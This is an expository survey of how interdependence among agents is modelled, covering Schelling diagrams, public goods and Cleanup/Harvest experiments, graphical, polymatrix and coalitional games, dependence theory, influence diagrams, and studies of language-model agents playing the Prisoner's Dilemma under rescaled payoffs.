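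Agents in the current version start with one token of each kind and return to that state after every encounter. (In the first version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), they started with none, and only the loser's tokens were reset.) The second agent in the example has therefore collected nothing, and the first has collected two C tokens. If the first had collected two D tokens instead, it would have received 2.25. An agent must collect eight D tokens and no C tokens to defect with probability 0.9, and its partner may hit it before it finishes. Cooperation is thus a matter of degree and takes time. An agent cannot see what its partner holds, but it can watch which tokens the partner picks up and respond before they meet.

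Researchers still use these games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on Melting Pot's versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Melting Pot tests agents with partners they did not train with, which guards against the overfitting that Lanctot and colleagues found. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these partners include agents that always cooperate, agents that play tit-for-tat, and agents that play grim trigger or a version of it that tolerates one or two defections first.

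The designers know the matrix for each encounter exactly, but it is not the matrix for the whole episode. Against grim trigger, for example, an agent does best to keep cooperating, although defection dominates in each encounter. Tokens can also run out. When Agapiou and colleagues place an agent among seven cooperators, the C tokens become scarce, so cooperating takes extra time that the encounter matrix does not account for. Researchers still have to estimate the whole-episode payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies by running the policies against each other, as in Gathering.

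## How are interactions among many agents represented?

A full payoff table for n agents with k actions each contains n·kⁿ numbers, because there are kⁿ combinations of actions and each combination needs a payoff for every agent. When Melting Pot places an agent among seven cooperators, for example, a table for the eight agents would contain 2,048 numbers if each had only two actions. Ten agents with two actions would need 10,240 numbers, and twenty would need almost 21 million. This growth also affects learning. Du and colleagues warn that training times may explode for algorithms that model all joint actions directly.

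More compact representations exist, but each relies on an assumption about how agents affect one another.

| Representation | Assumption | Numbers for ten agents with two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | None | 10,240 |
| Schelling diagram | Agents are interchangeable | 20 |
| Mean-field game | Agents are interchangeable and no single one matters | Two curves, however large the population |
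| Graphical game on a ring | Only its two neighbours affect an agent | 80 |
| Polymatrix game with all pairs | The effects of other agents add up | 360 |
| Coalitional game | Groups can make binding agreements | 1,023, one per group |

### Interchangeable agents

An agent's payoff often depends on how many of the others cooperate but not on which ones. Let C(m) be its payoff for cooperating when m others cooperate, and D(m) its payoff for defecting. With ten agents, m runs from 0 to 9, so 20 numbers are enough. A Schelling diagram plots these payoffs as two curves against m. It is named after Thomas Schelling, who in 1973 analysed choices such as whether to wear a hockey helmet. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used Schelling diagrams for learning agents because a payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than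 two agents. With two agents, the diagram contains the usual four payoffs: C(1) is R, C(0) is S, D(1) is T and D(0) is P.

The standard example is the public goods game, which Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, set out in general form. Each of n agents receives e tokens and puts some number c of them into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor M, and all agents share it equally, so agent i receives

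uᵢ = e − cᵢ + (M/n)·(c₁ + … + cₙ)

Suppose three agents have one token each and the multiplier M is 1.5. Every token in the fund returns 0.5 to each agent. If m of the other agents contribute, an agent receives 0.5(m + 1) if it contributes its token and 1 + 0.5m if it keeps it.

| Others who cooperate (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating, C(m) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defecting, D(m) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

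An agent always receives 0.5 more by defecting, but each agent receives 1.5 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect. In general, contributing a token lowers its owner's payoff by 1 − M/n and raises the group's total by M − 1, so the game is a social dilemma when M is between 1 and n.

A Schelling diagram for n agents shows a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. C(n − 1) > D(0): mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
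2. C(n − 1) > C(0): mutual cooperation is better than cooperating alone.
3. D(m) > C(m) when m is small (fear), when m is large (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues (2018) count the agent itself among the cooperators in their inequalities, so one inequality refers to the average payoff of cooperators when there are none. The version here compares the curves at the same m, as the diagram does.

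The definition does not include an equivalent of the two-agent condition 2R > T + S. The earlier game with R = 3, S = 0 and T = 7 therefore meets the definition if P is 1, even though its agents would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A larger group may also earn more in total when only some agents cooperate than when all do.

### Diagrams for Harvest and Cleanup

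In Harvest, agents are tempted to take too much from a shared resource, and in Cleanup, to let others do the work of providing one. Nobody can calculate the curves for such environments directly, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them in 2018 by forcing agents into roles and training them. In Harvest, they prevented the cooperators from picking apples where few remained. In Cleanup, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the cooperators a small reward for the group's success. Both five-agent diagrams met the definition of a social dilemma, and the one for Cleanup showed greed.

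The 2025 study tested Cleanup on 120 people in groups of five. It counted a person as a cooperator in an episode if they spent at least 76 steps cleaning, a natural break in the data. The average numbers of apples eaten were:

| | No others cooperate | All four others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 150.0 | 372.2 |
| Defector | 109.6 | 465.5 |

These payoffs are in the same order as in Chicken. There is greed, but there is no fear because a lone cleaner eats more than anyone does when the river stays dirty. The curves must cross between the two columns, so the estimated game has an equilibrium with at least one cleaner and at least one free rider.

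However, the participants chose whether to clean, so the columns compare different groups. Groups cleaned more when members could recognise one another, and they may have differed in other ways. The payoffs also omit the fines that participants could impose on each other.

Hughes and colleagues also tested for a dilemma by comparing results within and across groups. Within a group, people who cleaned more than average ate fewer apples than average, but groups that cleaned more ate more. This reversal is consistent with a social dilemma but does not establish one. In the public goods formula, an agent that contributes one token more than another ends up with one token less, whatever M is. If M were 4 in the three-agent game, contributing a token would return 4/3 of a token to the contributor, so everyone should contribute, yet contributors would still earn less than free riders in the same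 group. A Schelling diagram avoids this problem by comparing an agent's two options while the others' behaviour stays fixed.

Later estimates agree about greed in Cleanup but differ about Harvest. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran groups of seven reinforcement learners, with cooperators trained on a shared reward and defectors on individual rewards. In their open version of Harvest, an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate and by defecting if some defect, much as in a Stag Hunt. A single defector severely reduces the others' returns because it takes the last apple in a patch, and the patch never recovers. In a version with two separate rooms, it takes more than one defector to do such damage. In Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate.

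*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used five copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna in variants of both games with hidden rules. The prompts told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own scores. In this version of Harvest, defectors scored higher whatever the others did, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both the environments and the meaning of "cooperator" differed from those in *SocialJax*. A Schelling diagram, like an empirical payoff matrix, describes a particular set of policies. For example, the defector's prompt did not forbid cleaning, so the Cleanup diagram shows the effect of an instruction rather than of cleaning itself.

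The same study also put five different models in one group, where the assumption of interchangeable agents is doubtful. In Cleanup, where one agent can clean the river for everyone, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two other models almost stopped. It earned far less than in a group of only its own copies, but the mixed group still collected more apples than any single-model group except Claude's. In Harvest, where one agent's restraint cannot protect the apples from four others, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once the others stripped the patches. The comparison rests on only three episodes per game.

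### Very large populations

When there are a large number of interchangeable agents, we can replace the number m with a share x of the population and ignore any single agent's effect on x. The result is a mean-field game. Suppose a large fleet of delivery robots can use a short corridor, which takes 10 + 20x seconds if a share x of the fleet uses it, or a long corridor, which always takes 20 seconds. In equilibrium both corridors take equally long, so half the fleet uses each corridor, and every robot needs 20 seconds. If only a quarter of the fleet used the short corridor, those robots would need 15 seconds and the rest would still need 20. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient, although no robot can gain by switching.

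If the environment has states, a mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy and a forecast of what share of the population will be in each state at each step. The policy must be a best response to the forecast, and the forecast must be correct if every agent follows the policy. A common way to look for an equilibrium is to revise the policy and the forecast in turn until neither changes. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of agents.

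The mean-field approximation is poor when one agent can change the outcome for everyone. For example, a mean-field model of the open Harvest game would leave out the damage done by a single defector among seven agents.

### Neighbours

In a graphical game, each agent is a point in a network, and its payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013) gives the example of salespeople who compete only with those in adjacent regions. If ten agents with two actions each form a ring, each agent's payoff table covers its own action and those of its two neighbours, so it has 2³ = 8 entries, and the ten tables have 80 in total. An agent can still affect distant agents by changing what its neighbours do, which in turn changes what their neighbours do.

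The ring of language-model agents described earlier would be a graphical game if it had no team bonus, which depends on everyone's actions.

If the network is a tree, meaning that it has no loops, Kearns and colleagues can find an equilibrium by passing small tables along it:

1. Choose one agent as the root, and start with the agents at the ends of the branches.
2. Each agent U sends a table to the next agent V on the way to the root. The table marks every pair of strategies for U and V that is compatible with equilibrium among U and the agents behind it.
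3. The root chooses a strategy that is a best response to strategies its neighbours have marked as compatible with it.
4. The choice travels back along the branches, and each agent selects a strategy that fits.

A strategy can be any probability between 0 and 1, so a complete table would be infinite. Kearns and colleagues therefore allow only probabilities on a grid, such as multiples of 0.01. Their method finds an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies, and its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the local tables.

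Networks with loops are harder to compute with. Jiang and Safari (2010) point out in *Pure Nash Equilibria* that a compact representation is not very useful unless we can also compute with it efficiently. They cite a fast test for whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists, but it requires a network close to a tree and agents with few neighbours and few actions.

### Pairs

A polymatrix game consists of a separate two-agent game for each connected pair. *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (2023) defines it so that each agent must use the same action with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs it receives from them. If ten agents with two actions each are all connected, they form 45 pairs, and each pair needs eight numbers, for a total of 360. A ring has only ten pairs, so the total is 80, the same as for a graphical game. A polymatrix game needs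 fewer numbers than a graphical game when agents have many neighbours. For an agent with nine neighbours, a graphical game needs 1,024 numbers and a polymatrix game needs 36.

The three-agent public goods game fits this form exactly. Suppose every pair plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 0.75, S = 0.25, T = 1 and P = 0.5. An agent that cooperates with two cooperators receives 0.75 from each game, or 1.5 in total, and one that defects against them receives 1 from each, or 2 in total. These totals match the table above, as do the others.

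Polymatrix games are compact but can still be hard to solve. *Social Network Games* (2012) proves that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium without randomisation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A polymatrix game also cannot represent group effects. Suppose three robots can lift a crate only if all of them try. Trying lowers a robot's payoff by 1, and a successful lift raises each robot's payoff by 4, so each receives 3 if all three try. A robot that tries without success receives −1, and one that does not try receives 0. If Robots 1 and 3 both try, Robot 2's decision to join raises Robot 1's payoff from −1 to 3. If Robot 1 tries but Robot 3 does not, Robot 1 receives −1 whatever Robot 2 does. In a polymatrix game, Robot 2's effect on Robot 1 would have to be the same in both cases, so no set of pairwise matrices can reproduce these payoffs.

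Pairwise matrices can still give the right best responses when the others' actions are certain, but they may give the wrong ones when those actions are uncertain. For example, suppose that in a pairwise version of the game, a robot that tries loses 3 and gains 2 for each other robot that tries. Trying is then worthwhile only if both others try, as in the real game. But if each of the others tries independently with probability 0.6, trying is worth 4 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.44 on average in the real game and 2 × 1.2 − 3 = −0.6 in the pairwise version. A robot using the pairwise version would therefore wrongly choose not to try.

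### Neighbours that change as agents move

A fixed network does not suit robots or vehicles that affect one another only when they are close. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) models agents that move at most one unit of distance per step and try to maximise their total reward. Each agent earns its own rewards, plus a reward or penalty for every other agent within a distance R, such as a penalty for a collision. Agents can communicate within a larger distance V, directly or through a chain of others. Because the rewards for interaction are summed over pairs, the model cannot represent a reward for moving a crate that takes three robots to lift.

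One of their policies has each communicating group act as if no other agents existed. This works because two agents in different groups are more than V apart and approach each other by at most two units per step. They therefore cannot affect each other for at least c steps, where c is (V − R)/2 rounded down, and discounting shrinks whatever happens later. DeWeese and Qu prove that, compared with the best policy for agents that can all communicate, the group loses at most

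2γᶜ⁺¹·r / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and r is the largest total reward or penalty possible in one step. The bound shrinks exponentially as agents see further.

With a discount factor of 0.9, however, this guarantee is uninformative until c reaches 21, because no two policies can differ by more than 20r. Agents would then need to see at least 42 units beyond the distance at which they affect each other. Another policy has agents plan c steps ahead, take one step and plan again. At this discount factor, its bound is one-tenth as large, or about 2r when c is 21. DeWeese and Qu also construct a case in which every policy with limited communication loses at least ½γᶜ⁺²·r/(1 − γ), about 0.44r for the same values, which limits how much the guarantee can be improved.

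Splitting agents into groups can save a lot of memory. If ten agents can each be in 100 positions, a policy that specifies what to do for every combination of positions has 10²⁰ entries. If the agents always stayed in five separate pairs, 50,000 entries would be enough. The saving disappears when all the agents form one group. DeWeese and Qu tested their policies only in small simulations and left reinforcement learning for future work. Because their agents all pursue the same total reward, the results do not apply to social dilemmas.

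### Values for groups

A coalitional game leaves out individual actions and assigns every possible group a value, which is the total its members can secure by working together. In the crate example, the group of three has a value of 9 and every smaller group has a value of 0. The model assumes that members can make binding agreements about what to do and how to divide the proceeds. A division is in the core if no group receives less than its own value, so that no group would gain by leaving.

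The value of a coalition often depends on what outsiders do, which a payoff table does not specify. In the three-agent public goods game, the whole group can earn 4.5. If outsiders stop contributing when someone leaves, a single agent can secure 1 and a pair 2, so an equal split of 1.5 each is in the core. If outsiders keep contributing, an agent that leaves can secure 2. The three agents would then need at least 6 in total to stay, which is more than the group can earn, so the core is empty.

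## Which other formal models describe how agents depend on one another?

All the representations so far start from payoffs. Other models start from goals that agents cannot achieve alone, from a diagram of what each agent knows and affects, or from a record of how agents behaved.

### Goals, plans and missing actions

Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maria Miceli and Amedeo Cesta brought dependence theory into research on artificial agents in 1992. It begins with the observation that agents often lack something their plans require. A doctoral student who wants to register at a university, for example, can fill in the form but cannot sign it for the advisor. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, define the relation formally. Agent i depends on agent j for a goal if:

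1. i has the goal and at least one plan for achieving it.
2. i cannot carry out any of these plans alone.
3. at least one of the plans needs an action that i cannot perform and j can.

Agent i's dependence on j is unilateral if j does not depend on i for any goal. Dependence is mutual if i and j depend on each other for the same goal, as the student and the advisor do if the advisor also wants the student to register. It is reciprocal if they depend on each other for different goals. The theory predicts that mutual dependence leads to cooperation and that reciprocal dependence leads to social exchange, in which each agent helps the other with a different goal. Unilateral dependence gives j power over i and no reason to help i.

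Payoffs show how the two predictions differ. Suppose achieving a goal adds 4 to an agent's payoff and acting subtracts 1. In the mutual case, both agents must act to achieve a goal they share, while in the reciprocal case, each agent's action achieves the other's goal.

| Dependence | Both act | Only this agent acts | Only the other acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
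| Reciprocal | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The first row is a Stag Hunt and the second is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent in the second row does best by accepting help and giving none, so the predicted exchange requires some assurance that both agents will do their part. Dependence theorists recognise this problem and advise agents to prefer partners who share their goal.

### A network of three researchers

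*DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) applies the theory to an imaginary research laboratory. Agent 5 studies multi-agent systems, Agent 6 telecommunications and Agent 7 signal processing. Each has three goals.

| Agent | Goal | Actions it lacks | Who can perform them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Write a paper on multi-agent systems | Typesetting | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | Write a paper that also covers social simulation | Typesetting; writing the section on social simulation | 6 or 7; nobody |
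| 5 | Review a programming paper | None | |
| 6 | Write a telecommunications paper | None | |
| 6 | Review a signal-processing paper | Analysing the paper | 7 |
| 6 | Review a software-engineering paper | Analysing the paper | Nobody |
| 7 | Write a signal-processing paper | None | |
| 7 | Review a telecommunications paper | Analysing the paper | 6 |
| 7 | Review a software-engineering paper | Analysing the paper | Nobody |

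Agents 6 and 7 are reciprocally dependent, because each can analyse a paper that the other has to review. The theory predicts that they will exchange reviews. Agent 5 depends unilaterally on them for typesetting, and help from either would be enough. It has nothing to offer in return, since neither needs a section on multi-agent systems. Three of the nine goals are impossible for any agent to achieve.

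In the DEPINT program, each agent keeps its own record of the others' goals, actions and plans. It chooses its most important achievable goal, then the cheapest workable plan, and then a partner if it needs one. Sichman reports four situations from the point of view of Agent 5, which gives the social simulation paper an importance of 30, the other paper 20 and the review 10:

1. Agent 5 is alone. It does the review, the only goal it can achieve.
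2. Agents 6 and 7 arrive, so the paper on multi-agent systems becomes achievable. Agent 5 asks each of them to typeset it. Both refuse because it offers nothing in exchange, and it returns to the review.
3. Agent 8 arrives. It can typeset and wants the same paper written, but has no plan for writing it. Agent 5 now prefers Agent 8 to the other two, and Agent 8 accepts.
4. Agents 6, 7 and 8 leave and Agent 9 arrives. Agent 5 wrongly infers that Agent 9 can write about social simulation, and proposes the most important paper. Agent 9 corrects the mistake, and Agent 5 updates its record and eventually goes back to the review.

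These runs show that a program can follow the theory and adapt as agents come and go. They are not evidence for the theory's predictions, because Sichman programmed the agents to refuse requests that offered them nothing. A user also typed in whatever the agents were supposed to perceive or infer. The agents never tried to deceive or exploit one another, an assumption that removes the temptation in the second row of the payoff table.

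One agent can also depend on another without either noticing. In *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* (1995), Sichman and Demazeau describe an agent that does not know that another agent could help it. If the potential helper can achieve its own goal alone, it has no reason to make contact either, so the two may never discover that one has power over the other.

### From cycles to agreements

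DEPINT allows coalitions of only two agents, which can rule out useful exchanges. Suppose Agent 1 needs help from Agent 2, Agent 2 from Agent 3, and Agent 3 from Agent 1. In each pair, only one agent depends on the other, so each agent would refuse the request it received. Yet if receiving help adds 4 to an agent's payoff and giving it subtracts 1, each agent would gain 3 if all three helped.

Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (2010), make cycles of dependence central by defining dependence within a game. Agent i depends on agent j for an outcome if j's action in that outcome is a best response for i, meaning that j could not have done anything better for i given what everyone else does. A stricter version requires j's action to be the best for i whatever the others do.

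In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent depends on the other for mutual cooperation, because each takes the action that is best for its partner. Each agent depends only on itself for mutual defection. If only one agent cooperates, both agents' actions are best for the defector and neither is best for the cooperator.

Grossi and Turrini call an outcome reciprocal if the agents can be divided into groups in which dependence forms a cycle through every member. An agent that depends on itself forms a cycle of one, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both reciprocal. They prove that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when the agents could make it an equilibrium by reassigning control of their actions without changing their preferences. They illustrate this with two horsemen in a race whose prize goes to the owner of the slower horse. Neither rider wants to move until a passer-by suggests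 that they swap horses, which gives each a reason to ride fast. Similarly, if each prisoner chose the other's action, each would make the other cooperate, because this would raise its own payoff from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4.

An agreement consists of a reciprocal outcome and a reassignment that makes that outcome an equilibrium. One agreement dominates another if some group can use the first to make all its members better off, whatever the remaining agents agree among themselves. The main result is that an agreement is undominated exactly when its outcome is in the core of a coalitional game in which groups can secure outcomes only through agreements. This result uses the stricter version of dependence and needs only each agent's ranking of the outcomes, not the sizes of the payoffs.

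In the three-agent cycle, an undominated agreement can only result in everyone helping. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, it can only result in mutual cooperation, because each agent does better when its partner cooperates, whatever the agent itself does.

The theory is less useful when no action is always best for anyone. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Which of its partner's actions is best for an agent depends on the agent's own action, so no agreement exists under the stricter definition. All four outcomes are therefore in the core, including the two mismatches. Under the definition, an agent also depends on another agent that cannot affect it, because all of the other agent's actions are equally good for it. This would not count as dependence in the original theory.

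Agreements must also be binding. The theorem identifies agreements that no group would abandon for a better one, but a prisoner who regained control of its own action would still defect. In *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, Grossi and Turrini extend the result to agreements among only some of the agents, comparing these agreements on the assumption that outsiders may do anything. Other researchers have used dependence to simplify calculations. For example, *Dependency in Cooperative Boolean Games* uses dependence networks to make the core easier to compute.

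### Diagrams of knowledge and influence

A multi-agent influence diagram represents a game using nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and arrows into a utility show what affects the agent's payoff.

Suppose the crates aisle in the warehouse is blocked half the time. When it is open, the robots' payoffs are those of the original matrix. When it is blocked, a robot that goes there receives 0, while the parcels are worth 3 to a robot that goes to them alone and 1 to each robot if both go. Robot 1 has a camera that shows whether the aisle is open. Robot 2 has no camera but sees where Robot 1 goes before it chooses. The diagram has these arrows:

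| From | To |
|---|---|
| State of the aisle | Robot 1's decision, both utilities |
| Robot 1's decision | Robot 2's decision, both utilities |
| Robot 2's decision | Both utilities |

If Robot 1 goes to the crates only when the aisle is open, Robot 2 should follow it there, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If Robot 1 goes there regardless of what its camera shows, following has an average payoff of only 2, so Robot 2 should choose the parcels. Robot 2 needs to know the rule behind Robot 1's action to choose well. This makes Robot 1's decision strategically relevant to Robot 2's, as *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) uses the term.

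Giving Robot 2 a camera adds one arrow, from the aisle to its decision. Robot 2 then knows everything besides its own choice that affects its payoff, so it can decide without considering Robot 1's rule. This lets us solve the game in two steps. Robot 2 should follow Robot 1 to the crates if the aisle is open, and otherwise go to the parcels. Given this, Robot 1 should go to the crates when the aisle is open (a payoff of 4 rather than 1) and to the parcels when it is blocked (1 rather than 0).

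Koller and Milch provide a test that finds strategic relevance from the arrows alone. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) describes the test as checking whether another agent's rule could still carry information about the payoffs a decision affects, given that decision and everything its maker knows. The results show which decisions can be solved separately, and this can greatly reduce the work of finding equilibria in a large game.

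The equivalent matrix does not show these relationships. With two cameras, Robot 1 has 4 possible rules and Robot 2 has 16, so the matrix contains 64 cells and 128 average payoffs. The diagram needs only 16 payoffs and one probability. The same matrix could describe two agents that observe nothing and have 4 and 16 actions. Koller and Milch write in the abstract of their 2003 journal version that traditional representations "obscure much of the structure of real-world games".

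The matrix also contains an equilibrium in which both robots always go to the parcels, because Robot 2 plans not to follow Robot 1 even to an open crates aisle. Robot 2 would do worse by carrying out this plan, but it never has to, because Robot 1 never goes to the crates. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) studies stricter versions of equilibrium for these diagrams and provides software for computing equilibria.

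Diagrams save the most space when each payoff depends on only a few decisions, as in a graphical game. Nowicki's course slides, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, describe 2n landowners along a new road who each put up one of three kinds of building. The diagram has about 6n variables, while the game tree has 3²ⁿ final nodes. With ten owners, that is about 30 variables and 59,049 final nodes.

An influence diagram can also show what changes when we treat an adversary as an agent. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) begins with a causal graph, adds decisions and utilities for one agent, and then models the adversary's decision as strategic. Until that last step, the adversary in the model cannot adapt its behaviour to the agent's choices.

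### Does an agent respond to who is there?

None of these models establishes that actual agents respond to one another. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) show why rewards alone cannot establish this. Two agents in separate mazes might each receive the average of their two scores. Their rewards would be perfectly correlated, although neither could see or influence the other's actions. If each agent can either solve its maze or fail, the interdependence index computed from payoffs would be 0.5 and correspondence would be 1.

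One proposed measure is action dependency, which is how much an agent's behaviour changes when its companions change. A tester runs the agent with different sets of companions, compares the resulting sequences of actions for every pair of sets, and takes a weighted average of the differences. Reward dependency is the same calculation applied to the agent's average reward.

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma for three rounds, once with a partner that always cooperates and once with one that always defects. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, its actions are C, C, C with the first partner and C, D, D with the second. Its action dependency is 2/3 if we measure it by the share of rounds in which its actions differ. An agent that always defects has an action dependency of 0, but its average reward still depends heavily on its partner, falling from 4 with the first to 1 with the second.

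A tester can compute action dependency without knowing any payoffs, but the result depends on which companions the tester chooses and how they compare sequences. A single early response can also change everything the agent does afterwards, which would look like continuous interaction.

### Who helps whom in a kitchen

A more specific measure records when one agent uses another's work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, developed one for human-AI teams and tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true or false. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the first makes true a fact the second requires, as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends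 up in a delivered soup and the cooks have not merely passed it back and forth.

Biswas and colleagues' approach resembles dependence theory, since one agent supplies what another's action needs. But they count help that an agent received whether or not that agent could have managed alone.

Researchers tested four AI agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, designed between 2022 and 2024 to work with unfamiliar partners. The agents' partners were a scripted cook, copies of themselves, models of human players and real people. The researchers recruited 36 people, five of whom took part in a pilot. They used two kitchen layouts, one in which the cooks could make soup only by passing things to each other and one in which either cook could do everything alone.

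In teams with people, the correlation between task reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 when cooperation was necessary and 0.19 when it was optional. Task reward was therefore a poor guide to cooperation in the optional layout. For example, COLE's teams earned more on average in the optional layout than in the one that required cooperation (76 against 57), but had far fewer constructive interdependencies (1.9 against 11.4). When paired with copies of themselves in the optional layout, COLE and HSP both earned 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP had 1.8.

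The high correlation results partly from how the measure is defined. Where cooks must pass ingredients to make soup, every delivered soup adds constructive interdependencies. The low correlation is more informative because it shows that teams could do well without much cooperation.

It does not show that those teams should have cooperated more. The agents ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of people's apparent offers in the optional layout, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in the other. But the measure counts any onion placed on the counter as an offer, whatever the person intended, and cooking alone can be a sensible choice. There is stronger evidence of a real failure with the scripted cook, which kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use, because HSP and FCP used none of them and earned nothing.

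In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more but earned about the same task reward, so the extra cooperation did not noticeably change how much soup they made.

### What each model needs and predicts

| Model | What must be known beforehand | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff matrix | Each agent's actions and its payoff for every combination | Best responses and equilibria |
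| Dependence network | Goals, plans and abilities | Who will ask whom for help, and who is likely to agree |
| Dependence game | Each agent's ranking of all outcomes | Which binding agreements are stable |
| Influence diagram | Payoffs, probabilities, and who knows and affects what | Equilibria, including how they change when agents learn more |
| Action dependency | Which companions to test; no payoffs | How much the agent will respond to similar companions |
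| Constructive interdependence | The goal, and each action's requirements and effects | Little by itself, since it describes what a team has done |

To build a dependence network, we need to know what agents can do but not how much they value each outcome. The network is also easy to update. When Agent 8 joins the laboratory, the others only need to record its goals, actions and plans, whereas a payoff matrix would need payoffs for every combination of its actions with everyone else's. But the network cannot show whether an exchange is worthwhile. If analysing the signal-processing paper took Agent 7 a week and its own review was worth only a day's work, it should refuse the exchange that the network predicts. To represent that refusal, we would have to add how much the agents value each outcome, which a payoff matrix already includes.

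## What do language-model agents do with a stated payoff matrix?

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent can read the whole payoff matrix in its prompt before choosing. It is hard to tell whether its choices depend on the payoffs or on the words around them.

### The usual experiment

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) contains a typical prompt. The model chooses Blue or Yellow in each of 100 rounds, and the prompt lists the model's points for each combination of choices. The points are those of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with Blue as cooperation.

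Most experiments of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Researchers write the rules and payoffs into a prompt. They give the actions neutral names, so that the model cannot simply react to a word like "cooperate".
2. If the game repeats, the prompt lists what both agents did in earlier rounds.
3. The model replies in text, and a program extracts the chosen action from the reply.
4. The program computes the payoffs, adds the round to the history and sends the next prompt.

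The software framework FAIRGAME automates these steps. According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, researchers list the payoffs, models, number of rounds and agents' personalities in a configuration file, and the program inserts them into a template for each language.

The prompt always contains more than the matrix. The Blue and Yellow prompt, for example, tells the model that it is "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". A model that then chooses Blue may be imitating a fallible person. A model that responds to the matrix should behave the same way when researchers change the prompt but not the incentives, and should change its behaviour when they alter the incentives enough to change the best response.

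### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Game theory predicts that rescaling payoffs in this way does not affect behaviour. Han, Huynh and colleagues tested this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) by having five commercial models each play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself.

The prompt described a criminal interrogation and stated the payoffs as penalties. Both agents received a penalty of 6 if they both chose Option A and 2 if they both chose Option B. If they chose differently, the one that chose A received no penalty and the other received 10. The prompt told each agent to minimise its total penalty, so A was defection and B was cooperation. It also announced the number of rounds and gave each agent a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Neither agent knew the other's persona.

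Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by ten different numbers, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. The smallest gave penalties of 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and the largest gave 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000. Each model played 2,000 games, covering every combination of the ten scales, five languages and four persona combinations, with ten repetitions of each. Across all models, there were 10,000 pairs of agents and 200,000 decisions.

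The table's first three columns of figures give the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales and the difference between them. The last two give the persona effect, the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones. Rates are percentages and differences are percentage points.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range | Persona effect, scales up to 0.1 | Persona effect, larger scales |
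|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 8.1 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | 19.0 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates would be above zero even if scale had no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. For every model, including Claude (p = 0.0025), shuffling rarely produced a gap as large as the real one. The size of the effect varied greatly. Claude's cooperation rate changed by 8 points, while Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating.

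Grok and GPT cooperated more as the numbers grew, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's cooperation dipped at some small scales before recovering. These changes partly cancelled out, so the average across all five models varied by only 15 points.

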